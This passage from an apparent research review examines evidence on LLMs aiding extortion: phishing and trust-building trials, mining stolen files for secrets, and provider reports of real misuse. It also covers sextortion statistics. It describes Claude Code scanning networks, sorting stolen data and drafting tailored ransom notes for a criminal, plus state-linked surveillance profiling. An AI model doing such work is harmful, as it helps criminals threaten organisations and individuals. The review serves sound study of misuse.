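Some models confidently name the wrong person more often than others. Fable 5.2 very rarely did this in the single-text test, but on the public texts, 3.3% of Gemini 4 Argon's answers and 5.1% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's named the wrong person with a confidence of at least 80%. DeepSeek made such mistakes about as often as it answered correctly.

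Low precision also gives people limited protection, because an extortionist who threatens the wrong person loses little more than the cost of the message. The recipient can perhaps ignore a private threat about posts they didn't write, but if the extortionist publishes the accusation, the recipient's family and employer have no easy way to check it. Wen and Li similarly write that a defence that steers an attacker towards an unrelated person "shifts the harm rather than removing it". They have not published the names behind their 43 matches, partly because some may belong to people who never gave an interview.

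## Finding compromising material and writing personalised messages

If a pseudonymous account's posts contain nothing compromising, an extortionist has to look elsewhere, for example in stolen files, before writing to the victim. Researchers have tested LLMs on finding such material and on writing messages, although the messages were deceptive emails and friendly chats, not threats.

### Searching private files for secrets

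*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) begins with a simple model of how criminals make money from hacked computers, in which an attack is worth the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. Ransomware does well on this measure because nearly everybody wants their files back, so attackers can make the same demand of every victim.

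Ransomware usually demands payment to unlock a computer, but that is seldom what a particular victim would pay most for. Somebody with good backups can ignore a locked computer but might pay a lot to keep their messages private. A criminal has to read those messages to exploit this. A person who spent a day on each of 1,000 infected computers would need about four working years, so criminals have had to choose between attacking many people in the same way and studying a few closely. Carlini and colleagues argue that LLMs will let criminals study each victim closely while still attacking many.

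They tested the reading part of this argument on about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first compared LLMs with a standard tool companies use to detect leaks of sensitive data. The tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its finds were genuine, while an LLM found over 600, and more than 95% were genuine. Running the tool on the whole collection cost $1.50, compared with $60 to $100 for the cheapest suitable LLMs.

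Unlike passwords, most secrets have no recognisable form. For the second test, the researchers sorted the emails into 150 sets, one for each employee, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe everyone that employee corresponded with. In one man's emails, the model inferred that one woman was his wife, because they wrote about groceries and errands, and concluded that he was having an affair with a colleague he was meeting in secret. Carlini and colleagues confirm that this was correct. A keyword search would have struggled to find the affair, because the evidence lay in the contrast between his emails with the two women.

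This is one success, and the researchers don't report how many secrets the model missed or how many innocent people it wrongly flagged. The Enron emails have also been public for more than twenty years, so the model's training data may have included them or articles about them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the affair reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee.

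The team also ran a model on 540 photos that one of them had taken with his phone in 2024. It identified his relatives, read birth dates and addresses from scanned documents, and found medical information on an invoice. Another model went through 680 recorded Enron phone calls, averaging about two minutes, for no more than $15 and found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. When the researchers translated some of the emails into other languages, the standard tool found only 21 passwords in the Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin versions, while the LLM's count changed by no more than 6%. A criminal could therefore use an LLM to search files in a language they can't read.

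The results were much worse where sensitive material was rare. A model flagged 210 of a million web images as showing private financial information, but only 12 did. At about a cent per image, each of those 12 cost over $800 to find. Private phones and computers probably contain a much higher share of sensitive images than the web does.

Carlini and colleagues didn't write a blackmail demand or test whether anyone would pay one. Their argument also assumes that the criminal already controls the victim's computer. They concluded that their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but expected this to change soon, because the price of a given level of LLM performance had fallen by between 9 and 900 times in three years. Willison (2025) quotes a later essay in which Carlini still describes tailored blackmail as something he expects. He argues that few people have committed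 any particular misdeed, such as lying on a CV, but that everyone very likely has something they could be blackmailed over. The Enron test offers little support for this, with one reported affair among 150 people, although people may be careful in work email.

### Emails written by LLMs

Phishing means tricking someone into opening a link or giving up a password, usually by email. Spear phishing targets a particular person. Both matter to extortion because a stolen password can give access to years of private messages. Phishing trials also measure whether an LLM can get a stranger to act on a message, which an extortionist also has to do.

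People at first wrote more effective phishing emails than LLMs did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which recipients clicked on 30% to 44% of the emails written by GPT and 69% to 79% of those written by people using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing emails credible and relevant. They clicked on 19% to 28% of generic phishing emails.

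For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails. Participants gave their university and field of study. An LLM agent then searched the web for each person in the two AI groups and wrote a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write an email. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of these people. For 8% the agent found the right person but little information, and for 4% it profiled the wrong person. The participants had told the researchers who they were, so these figures don't measure how well an agent could profile the owner of a pseudonymous account.

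The researchers divided participants at random into four groups:

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, toned down to pass email filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by the AI system alone | 54% |
| Written by the AI system and checked by a person | 56% |

With only about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the fully automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%, so the trial doesn't establish that the AI system and the experts were equally good. The experts sent everyone in their group the same email, which invited students of any subject to join research projects. Each AI email referred to the recipient's own work, but the AI emails did no better than this single well-chosen text. The AI system's main advantage was its cost of about four cents per email, while the researchers took 34 minutes to research and write one by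 hand. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates, so its results also describe the models of 2024.

Researchers can more easily show that LLMs match human writers when the emails are generic, because they can send them to more people. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared phishing emails written by LLMs and by people in a trial with about 9,000 employees of a large public university, and the two kinds were equally effective.

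In 2025 two of the same researchers worked with the news agency Reuters on a trial with older people, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025). They recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers knew that the study was about emails, but not that it involved phishing. Each received between one and three emails written by commercial chatbots, 268 in total. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link, and about 4% of the emails led to a click.

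This trial had no control group, although it is often cited as evidence that AI phishing works on older people. The volunteers received no human-written emails or ordinary spam for comparison, so the 11% click rate can't show whether AI made any difference. The emails were also templates sent to many people. Eight of the twelve clicks were on emails by Meta's models, three on emails by xAI's Grok and one on an email by Claude, while emails from DeepSeek and OpenAI's models got none. These counts are weak evidence of which model is the most persuasive, because the whole trial used only nine different emails, according to Carrier Management (2025), which carried the Reuters report.

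### How much personal details add

LLMs did less well in the largest trial of personalised emails. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran it as part of the regular phishing training at a German university with 7,741 staff. Starting with only email addresses, a program searched the web for each one and downloaded the first five results. Small open-weight models then extracted what the pages said about the person, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email. This took about 45 seconds and cost less than $0.03 per person.

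Recipients clicked on 10.0% of the LLM's personalised emails, compared with 3.7% for a generic email by GPT-4o and 4.1% for one by a person. A senior researcher also wrote emails to 100 people by hand, using the same public information and spending seven minutes on each. Recipients clicked on 24.2% of these. In the 2024 trial, by contrast, the AI emails did as well as those by experts. One likely reason for the difference is that Czybik's team used small models that run on a single graphics card, partly to protect the staff's data. In an informal test, ChatGPT wrote better profiles. The human emails were also more personal than those in the 2024 trial.

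Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation nearly triples the click rate. However, they could personalise emails only for people with public information, and most people who received generic emails had none. The two groups may differ in other ways, since an address that appears nowhere online may belong to somebody who rarely uses it. The researchers also sent generic emails to a few hundred people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows the share of delivered emails that got a click, by how much the program had found out about the recipient.

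| Public information | Personalised by LLM | Generic, by LLM | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with public information, personalised emails got about one and a half times as many clicks as the LLM's generic email and about twice as many as the human-written one. These ratios are rough, because each generic figure in the first three rows comes from only about 100 people. The personalised emails were also mostly about conferences, collaborations and seminars, which may simply interest university staff more than the staff survey and password reset in the generic ones.

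The people with the most public information were the least likely to click, and personalising their emails made almost no difference. Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the models, which tended to paraphrase long profiles until few concrete details remained. However, the differences they measured were small, with a typical email reusing 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. It seems at least as likely that prominent academics receive so many unsolicited invitations that they ignore most of them.

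Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied the amount of personal detail in phishing emails. They asked 180 American workers for their name, employer, job, duties, a colleague's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each participant. Two used only the employer, two added the name and job title, two added the duties, and two added the colleague and project. Participants knew all the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was and said what they would do if they received it.

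Average ratings rose from 56.6 out of 100 with the least detail to 64.3 with the most, and the share of participants who said they would open the link rose from 32% to 43%. These are modest gains for a lot of inside information. Participants were also only stating their intentions, and they knew the messages were fake, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how people would respond to real ones. Comparisons between the four levels of detail are more reliable because every participant saw all of them.

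Personal details can also put people off. When participants explained their ratings, they mentioned the fit with their own work 329 times, and a third of these comments were negative. One person received a message about lesson plans but doesn't write any. Another received one that mentioned a team their employer doesn't have. The participants had supplied the facts about themselves, but the model invented other details. An attacker who relies on inferred facts would make more mistakes, since some of the inferences would also be wrong.

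Models seem to invent most of what goes into a personalised email. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, had LLMs write over 18,000 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, but never sent them. A person's posts typically mentioned eight or nine names of people, places, organisations and other things. The emails contained between 17 and 50 names, but used only one or two facts from the target's posts, like a hobby or a recent trip. Human raters still found the emails more convincing than a collection of real phishing messages. This comparison is weak because criminals send most real phishing in bulk and put little effort into each message.

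These experiments suggest that a message has to fit the recipient's situation and that further private details add less. An email that suited students in general did as well as emails about each student's own research. But each email costs a few cents, so even a small gain would be worthwhile for an attacker.

### A week of conversation

A single email leaves little room to build trust. In romance-baiting, scammers befriend or court a stranger over weeks of text messages, then steer them towards a fake investment site. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of human trafficking forced to work there. In one operation of about 300 people that the researchers examined closely, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly through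 scripted chat. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish or translate messages and to draft replies. None described a scam that ran without people. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than commercial models.

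To find out whether an LLM could build trust, Gressel's team recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an LLM agent, mostly running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the researchers did not tell the volunteers that one was an AI. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' instructions but kept the conversation platonic. To seem human, the agent waited before answering, split long replies into several short messages, added typing errors and sometimes started a conversation itself. It also kept summaries of earlier days so that it could refer back to them.

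On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded about ten of the 22 people who completed the study (46%), and the human partners persuaded about four (18%). Volunteers reported trusting the agent more and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Some suspected at times that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided that they weren't.

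The study was very small, and several features of its design favoured the agent. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who did this as part of their normal work, whereas real scammers have months of practice and often face violence if they miss their targets. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the agent recommended a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out, and those who remained had agreed to talk to both partners every day. A real scammer has to keep the attention of somebody who can stop replying at any time.

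People also agree to install a free app much more readily than to send money. Gressel and colleagues chose the app request because they could not ethically simulate a theft, and they warn against reading the 46% as a prediction of financial losses. Their result matters most for extortion that begins with friendship or flirtation, where the criminal must win the victim's trust before the victim will share anything compromising.

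### From deception to threats

None of these experiments tested a threat, partly because such a test would be hard to justify. In the phishing trials, people who clicked on a link saw a page explaining the study, so they suffered little more than embarrassment. Someone who reads that a stranger is about to send their secrets to their family could panic or do something drastic before researchers could explain. Warning participants beforehand would remove the fear that the experiment is meant to study. Researchers could instead ask people how they would react to a hypothetical threat, but few people can predict what they would do when frightened.

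Researchers have avoided milder tests for similar reasons. Francia and colleagues used a survey because a field trial would have meant sending deceptive messages about real co-workers to real workplaces. Carlini and colleagues did not test several attacks, including sending personalised messages from a hacked computer to its owner's contacts, because they saw no easy way to test them realistically and ethically.

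The phishing results apply only partly to extortion. A phishing email succeeds when the reader doesn't notice that anything is wrong, so fluent writing and a plausible story matter a great deal. An extortion message is openly hostile, and the reader has to believe that the sender has the material, would release it, and would stay quiet if paid. Personal details probably matter more here than in phishing, because they serve as proof. A message that names the other person in an affair needs no literary skill, but a wrong name would make it unconvincing. This suggests that LLMs would help an extortionist more by identifying people and finding their secrets than by writing the threat, although no experiment described here has compared the two.

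A click also takes a second and costs nothing, while a payment takes longer, and in that time the victim may confide in a friend or the bank may intervene. One of the older volunteers who clicked on a link in the Reuters trial, a retired doctor aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

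## AI in data extortion: documented cases

Researchers have avoided testing threats, so the evidence on extortion comes from real crimes. Most of it comes from the companies that run the models, because they can see what criminals ask for, and the rest comes from police agencies and security companies.

### One criminal with a coding agent

The most detailed account is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). A single criminal used Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running programs, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, emergency services, healthcare providers and religious institutions.

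The model helped at almost every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, assisted while the criminal was inside the victims' networks, and copied and sorted the files, which included patient records, bank details and US Social Security numbers.

The criminal extorted the victims without locking their files. Claude read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each organisation, then drafted a separate ransom note for each. Each note gave the victim's financial figures and number of employees, made threats based on the regulations in its industry, and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also writes that some exceeded $500,000.

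Carlini and colleagues had predicted this kind of tailored extortion. Claude also drafted what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which set out ways to make money from each theft by blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals or extorting the individuals named in it. In one example, the stolen files come from an organisation that lives partly on donations, and one option is to threaten its biggest donors with disclosure. Anthropic labels its examples as simulated, so they aren't the original documents, and it doesn't report that the criminal approached any individual.

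Anthropic had records of what the criminal asked for and what Claude did, so its account of Claude's tasks is probably reliable. It knew less about what happened to the victims, which may be why it wrote "potentially". Anthropic describes Claude's demands as "optimal" but doesn't mention any payments, so readers can't tell whether the demands were well judged.

Anthropic also inferred that one person with AI can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. The range of work Claude did makes this plausible. But the criminal had given Claude Code a file of preferred methods, which suggests some experience, and Anthropic doesn't say what the same person could do without AI.

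### Extortion cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026. The largest extortion case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-extortion group. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the provider to pay.

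The affiliates often attacked companies that store data for other companies. This makes the extortion threat stronger, because the victim has to worry about its customers' secrets as well as its own. One affiliate used a software provider to reach the data of about 200 of the provider's customers. The same affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

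Anthropic describes how Claude helped these criminals break in and copy data, but does not say whether it wrote their demands. In the 2026 cases generally, Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. The 2025 case is therefore better evidence about extortion itself.

Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted the authorities and victims, but doesn't report whether anyone paid a ransom. The only income it mentions from the extorted companies is two "bug bounties", rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws. One attacker claimed to have collected these bounties, worth $2,000 and $5,000, from two companies they had also broken into.

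In a separate case, a Russian-speaking criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim during a campaign against hotel-booking and financial technology companies. The criminal wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. Anthropic doesn't report a sale or a payment.

OpenAI has published less about data extortion. None of the seven cases in its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), involves it. Its July report, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), describes a Cambodian network whose frauds included posing as police, accusing people of serious crimes and telling them to pay fines. This scheme did not need stolen files or secrets about the victims. The network's members used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to make images of forged documents, such as legal notices. The network may have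 contacted hundreds of people across all its schemes, and its members wrote of individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

### Ransomware services and negotiation

According to *IOCTA 2026* (2026), Europol's assessment of internet crime in 2025, extortionists have shifted from demanding money to unlock victims' files to demanding money not to publish stolen data. Companies have become better at recovering lost data, but they cannot undo a leak. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands. In many of them, a central group supplies the software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and give the group a share of each ransom.

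In August 2025 one such group, DragonForce, began offering to analyse stolen data and write call scripts, draft letters and advice reports to put pressure on the victim. The fee can exceed 20% of the ransom, and the group markets the service mainly to affiliates who attack high-revenue companies. Claude was doing much the same work for the lone criminal at about the same time. Europol doesn't say whether DragonForce uses AI for these tasks. Either way, criminals were already willing to pay for work that an LLM can do cheaply.

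Europol also reports that ransomware services are adding AI features to attract affiliates, and that some services offer help with negotiation. It doesn't say that chatbots conduct the negotiations. Claims that they do come mostly from security vendors, who sell protection against ransomware and so benefit when the threat seems more alarming. Their evidence often includes the criminals' own advertising, and a group recruiting affiliates has a similar reason to exaggerate. Such advertising is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has ever negotiated a ransom. Even a working chatbot would handle only one of the six steps of extortion, and probably not the hardest.

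### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025, the same week that Anthropic published its case, the security company ESET (2025) announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock contained written instructions for a freely available language model, which produced the attack code during the attack, whereas ordinary ransomware contains finished code. The program followed these instructions to determine whether to copy or lock the victim's files.

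Two days later, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Researchers at New York University's engineering school had built it to show that LLMs could carry out a complete attack. While testing it, they uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files for malware, without clearly marking it as academic work. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* adds that PromptLock did not work outside the laboratory.

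Despite its headline, ESET's first announcement called PromptLock a proof of concept, and its researchers had seen no sign of it in actual attacks, as Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) reports. iTnews later wrote that ESET had believed the files were working ransomware made by criminals, which doesn't match that announcement.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also recorded the episode in its monitor, which gathers news reports of AI incidents and hazards. The entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), correctly describes a prototype that had harmed nobody. Anyone who counted the monitor's entries without reading them would still include this university experiment in the total.

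The misunderstanding arose without anyone making anything up. A security company found a real demonstration that was no longer labelled as one and wrote a striking headline about it, and people who read only the headline came to believe there was a new kind of crime. Coverage of Anthropic's case also dropped a qualification. Anthropic had written "potentially affecting", but The Japan Times (2025) reported that the scheme had "impacted at least 17 organizations".

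### What AI companies can and cannot see

A provider sees only what people do with its own models. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Later that month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, so OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own computers. No provider can monitor models run this way, and criminals can run them too.

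Providers also choose which cases to publish, and they have an interest in appearing vigilant. Anthropic writes that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found, so they can't be used to estimate how common extortion is or whether it is growing. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That sample is less selective but, like the published cases, includes only users the company caught.

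The evidence providers see may also be false. In its scam cases, OpenAI relies mainly on what the scammers typed, and it warns that it can't confirm their figures. Scammers who report to a boss or want to impress a partner may inflate their results.

It is hard to judge whether AI made a crime possible or only easier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were mostly fitting AI into their existing ways of working. The company had seen no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive abilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). A year later, Anthropic argued that AI had removed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded groups and individuals. These findings can be reconciled, because models improved a great deal in that year and Anthropic agrees that none of the attacks in its 2026 report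 depended on an entirely new technique. It argues that the difference lies in cost and speed.

There is no comparison group for these cases, but an earlier ShinyHunters campaign offers a rough one. Europol reports that in a campaign launched in May 2025, the group took more than a billion customer records by tricking companies into connecting a malicious app to their Salesforce accounts, and it doesn't mention AI in that campaign. If the group could steal on that scale by deceiving employees, AI probably didn't make its later thefts possible, though it may well have let fewer people attack more companies at once.

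Some evidence doesn't depend on AI providers. In 2025, leaks exposed the negotiation messages of the ransomware group LockBit and the internal chats of another group, Black Basta. Such records could show whether criminals use chatbots to negotiate and whether this leads victims to pay more.

### Exposing people

Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations. Working alone, they also built a search engine that combined the stolen files with older leaks, including national health identifiers and justice-system data, totalling tens of millions of rows. The resulting dark-web sites doxxed people linked to the targeted political movement, meaning they published private details without consent, and users could look people up by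 name. Doxxing is often intended to invite harassment.

This is the strongest example in these reports of AI letting one person do what would once have taken a team. The system joined records that already contained names or identity numbers, so it started with a name and found private facts. Deanonymisation, as tested on forum accounts, works in the other direction. Anthropic doesn't report a ransom demand.

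Most of the other cases involve governments. The first four in the table come from Anthropic and the last from OpenAI.

| User | What the AI did | People targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Built tools to identify messenger users and match phone numbers to people; analysed 155,216 tweets | 39 opposition and diaspora accounts named from the tweets; one unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year |
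| A group linked to Iran | Helped build and run an automated profiling system, starting from an existing list of targets | Hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora |
| A Chinese religious-affairs intelligence desk | Wrote dossiers that listed scandals and usable leverage | Religious leaders and private citizens across Asia |
| A probable contractor for Chinese state security | Matched identities across platforms and picked out people under financial or family pressure | Uyghurs in Syria, and people with access to Uyghur military units there |
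| The user linked to Chinese law enforcement | Edited reports that described a website exposing personal information | More than 20 dissidents |

Claude refused some of these requests, including the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling, but it fulfilled many of their requests for surveillance software. Both companies banned the accounts involved. They seldom know what happened to the people the users profiled.

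The Chinese dossiers come closest to preparation for blackmail, since their templates included space for each target's weak points. But the desk was mostly studying people whose names it already knew, and Anthropic reports no threats or demands. The Iranian tools were meant to identify the people behind unknown accounts, but for surveillance, and Anthropic doesn't describe them as using people's writing to do this.

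None of these cases combines automated deanonymisation with a demand for money, so their combined use remains unconfirmed. Data extortionists have little need for deanonymisation because the files they steal usually contain names. Security services have ways to put pressure on people other than demanding money.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the crime doesn't happen. A criminal could identify someone with one company's model and write the extortion message with another's, so neither company would see the whole crime. A victim who pays to keep an anonymous account secret also has a strong reason not to tell the police. Anthropic's 2026 cases end in August, before it released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the two models that have done best at naming an author from a single text.

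## Sextortion: how the crime works and where AI enters it

Strangers already extort large numbers of people through financial sextortion. They seldom need to deanonymise anyone, because they can usually find a victim's friends and family through the victim's own social media account.

### From first contact to demand

The offender usually uses a false profile to pose as someone attractive, often of about the victim's age, and proposes exchanging intimate pictures. The most detailed evidence of what follows comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. The IWF and the counselling service Childline run Report Remove, which lets under-18s report images of themselves and have them blocked. Victims often submit their chat logs too. According to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, the offender turns aggressive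 and demands money soon after receiving a picture.

Offenders usually threaten to send the picture to the victim's family, friends or school, or to post it publicly, and they ask for money or gift cards, according to the IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). Romance scammers may court a victim for weeks, but Sumsub's *On the Hunt for the Men Blackmailing Minors Online* reports that a sextortionist can make the threat within hours.

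In *The state of sextortion in 2025*, a report by the American child-safety organisation Thorn, 44% of victims said someone had recorded them or taken screenshots without their consent.

Most sextortion attempts fail. In 2024 Meta examined a set of Nigerian sextortion accounts and found that most of their attempts had not succeeded, according to ABC News' *Meta takes down thousands of Facebook accounts running sextortion scams from Nigeria*. However, *Yahoo Boys* (2024) cites internal Snapchat data showing that 31% of teenagers approached by a sextortionist shared a compromising photo.

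In November 2026 the Associated Press (AP) and the documentary series FRONTLINE published an investigation into sextortion. According to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026), they found that offenders moved money across borders with gift cards and with PayPal accounts belonging to "money mules", people who pass on the proceeds of crime. In the one case where they interviewed both the offender and the victim, the offender wanted more money after a first payment of $500.

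### Victims and offenders

In 2025 boys accounted for 98% of the Report Remove reports that involved sextortion, and most were aged 14 to 17. The FBI also names boys of that age as the main targets among children. But child-protection organisations don't count adult victims. Meta found that the Nigerian accounts mostly targeted adult men in the United States. Australia's online safety regulator received more than 2,000 complaints about sexual extortion in the second half of 2025, and men aged 18 to 24 were the most affected, according to Xinhua's *Social media giants failing to address rising rates of sexual extortion* (2026).

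Some sextortion offenders demand money, while others want more images or continued contact. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion and Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 about their experiences as minors, and 20% of the teenagers had been victims of sextortion. CameraForensics' *What is online child sexual extortion ('sextortion')?* (2026) reports that only 22% of the victims had been blackmailed for money, which would be about 4% of the teenagers. Thorn's *New data reveals the devastating toll of sextortion on kids* reports that 36% of victims knew the offender in real life, often as a partner or schoolmate.

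The FBI has traced many of the financial cases to Nigeria, where people call online fraudsters "Yahoo Boys". FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026) describes one of them, a student in his early twenties who had learned the method from friends. Others live in "Hustle Kingdoms", where an experienced scammer trains newcomers and takes a cut of their earnings. Blackmail scripts circulate openly. Organised groups also commit the crime, and the charity International Justice Mission has traced reports of child sextortion to scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar.

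Police solve few of these cases. In June, four Tennessee state agents were trying to identify and locate more than 150 child victims, according to the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation (TBI, 2026).

### What the counts cover

The largest count of child victims comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States. It received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, or about 137 a day (NCMEC, 2026). The FBI counts sextortion of every kind, and its 2024 total was more than double that of three years earlier, according to GhanaWeb (2025). In Britain, the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* announced in October 2026 that the year's reports had already passed the 2025 total, with 95% involving boys.

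| Organisation | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Financial sextortion of minors | over 36,000 | over 50,000 | over 40,000 by August |
| FBI | Sextortion of all kinds | 55,000 | over 75,000 | not yet published |
| IWF | Report Remove reports with confirmed illegal images that mention sextortion | 23% of confirmed reports | 394 (34%) | above the 2025 total by October |

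At the pace of its first seven or eight months, NCMEC would receive between 60,000 and 70,000 reports in 2026.

These are counts of reports, so they can rise because more victims come forward. The IWF thinks its own publicity probably contributed to the increase in 2025. Publicity alone would not obviously explain why sextortion also made up a larger share of the reports, unless it reached sextortion victims in particular. That is possible because police refer children to the service. The IWF's figures also miss some cases, because analysts mark a report as sextortion only if the child mentions it or the image makes it clear. They include cases where the demand was for more images rather than money.

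Surveys give far higher numbers. FRONTLINE cites researchers at two American universities who found that nearly 15% of middle and high school students said they had been victims, three times the share a decade ago. That would be several million students, compared with 50,000 reports a year to NCMEC. The survey covers sextortion at any time in a student's life and by anyone, including former partners. Many victims also never report the crime, and 16% of those in Thorn's survey had told nobody.

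Counts of deaths are also incomplete, because they can include only deaths that somebody connected to the crime. According to FRONTLINE, the cybersecurity analyst Paul Raffile has recorded more than 60 under-18s worldwide who have died by suicide after financial sextortion since the end of 2021.

*Meta and feds target West African sextortion networks* (Price, 2026) reports that Meta removed more than 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months. In 2024 Meta announced that it had removed 63,000 accounts linked to Nigeria. Comparing the two figures doesn't show growth, because the earlier one covers a single sweep in one country. The number of accounts also isn't the number of offenders, since one offender can run many accounts and some of the suspected accounts may belong to innocent people.

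### Technology companies' choices

The AP investigation *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (2026) reports that some recent changes by technology companies are making young people more vulnerable to sextortion.

TikTok began letting users exchange images in direct messages in 2025. Reports of financial sextortion on the platform then rose steeply, according to data from Cybertip.ca, a Canadian reporting hotline. The rise is plausible evidence that the feature helped offenders, who need a way to receive pictures. But some offenders may have moved from other apps, in which case total reports would have risen less than TikTok's share of them. TikTok said it reminds users to share images only with people they trust.

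The other example is end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message. Meta finished making it the default on Facebook Messenger in 2024, and said it had first developed safety features that work in encrypted chats. Companies in the United States must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but they can't report messages they can't read. NCMEC said that encryption contributed to a 19% drop in the reports it received in 2024. The drop is good evidence that encryption hides crimes, but weaker evidence that it causes them. NCMEC's figures for sextortion may therefore be too low.

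### False profiles, translation and conversation

AI could help an offender create a false profile, write in the victim's language, hold the conversation or fabricate the picture. Figures exist only for fabricated pictures, and those figures are hard to interpret.

The magazine Policing Insight describes false identities as a common tactic of sextortionists. An image generator can produce a face that a reverse image search won't find, but offenders were already deceiving victims with photos of real people. The counts in the table don't separate profiles that use generated faces from those that use real photos.

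Translation probably matters less in sextortion than in other frauds. English is Nigeria's official language and the main language of the United States, Britain and Australia, where many of the known victims live. Translation would matter more if Nigerian offenders targeted victims in Japan or Brazil, or if scam compounds in Southeast Asia took up sextortion on a larger scale. Gressel and colleagues found that workers in such compounds already use chatbots for translation, though in romance scams rather than sextortion.

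A chatbot could also conduct the conversation. In the same researchers' trial, an LLM agent won more trust in a week than human partners did, but sextortionists need trust for only a few hours, and their existing scripts evidently work well enough. The main gain would be reaching more people, since a program can talk to hundreds at once. However, the offenders are young people with few other ways to earn money, so human labour is already cheap.

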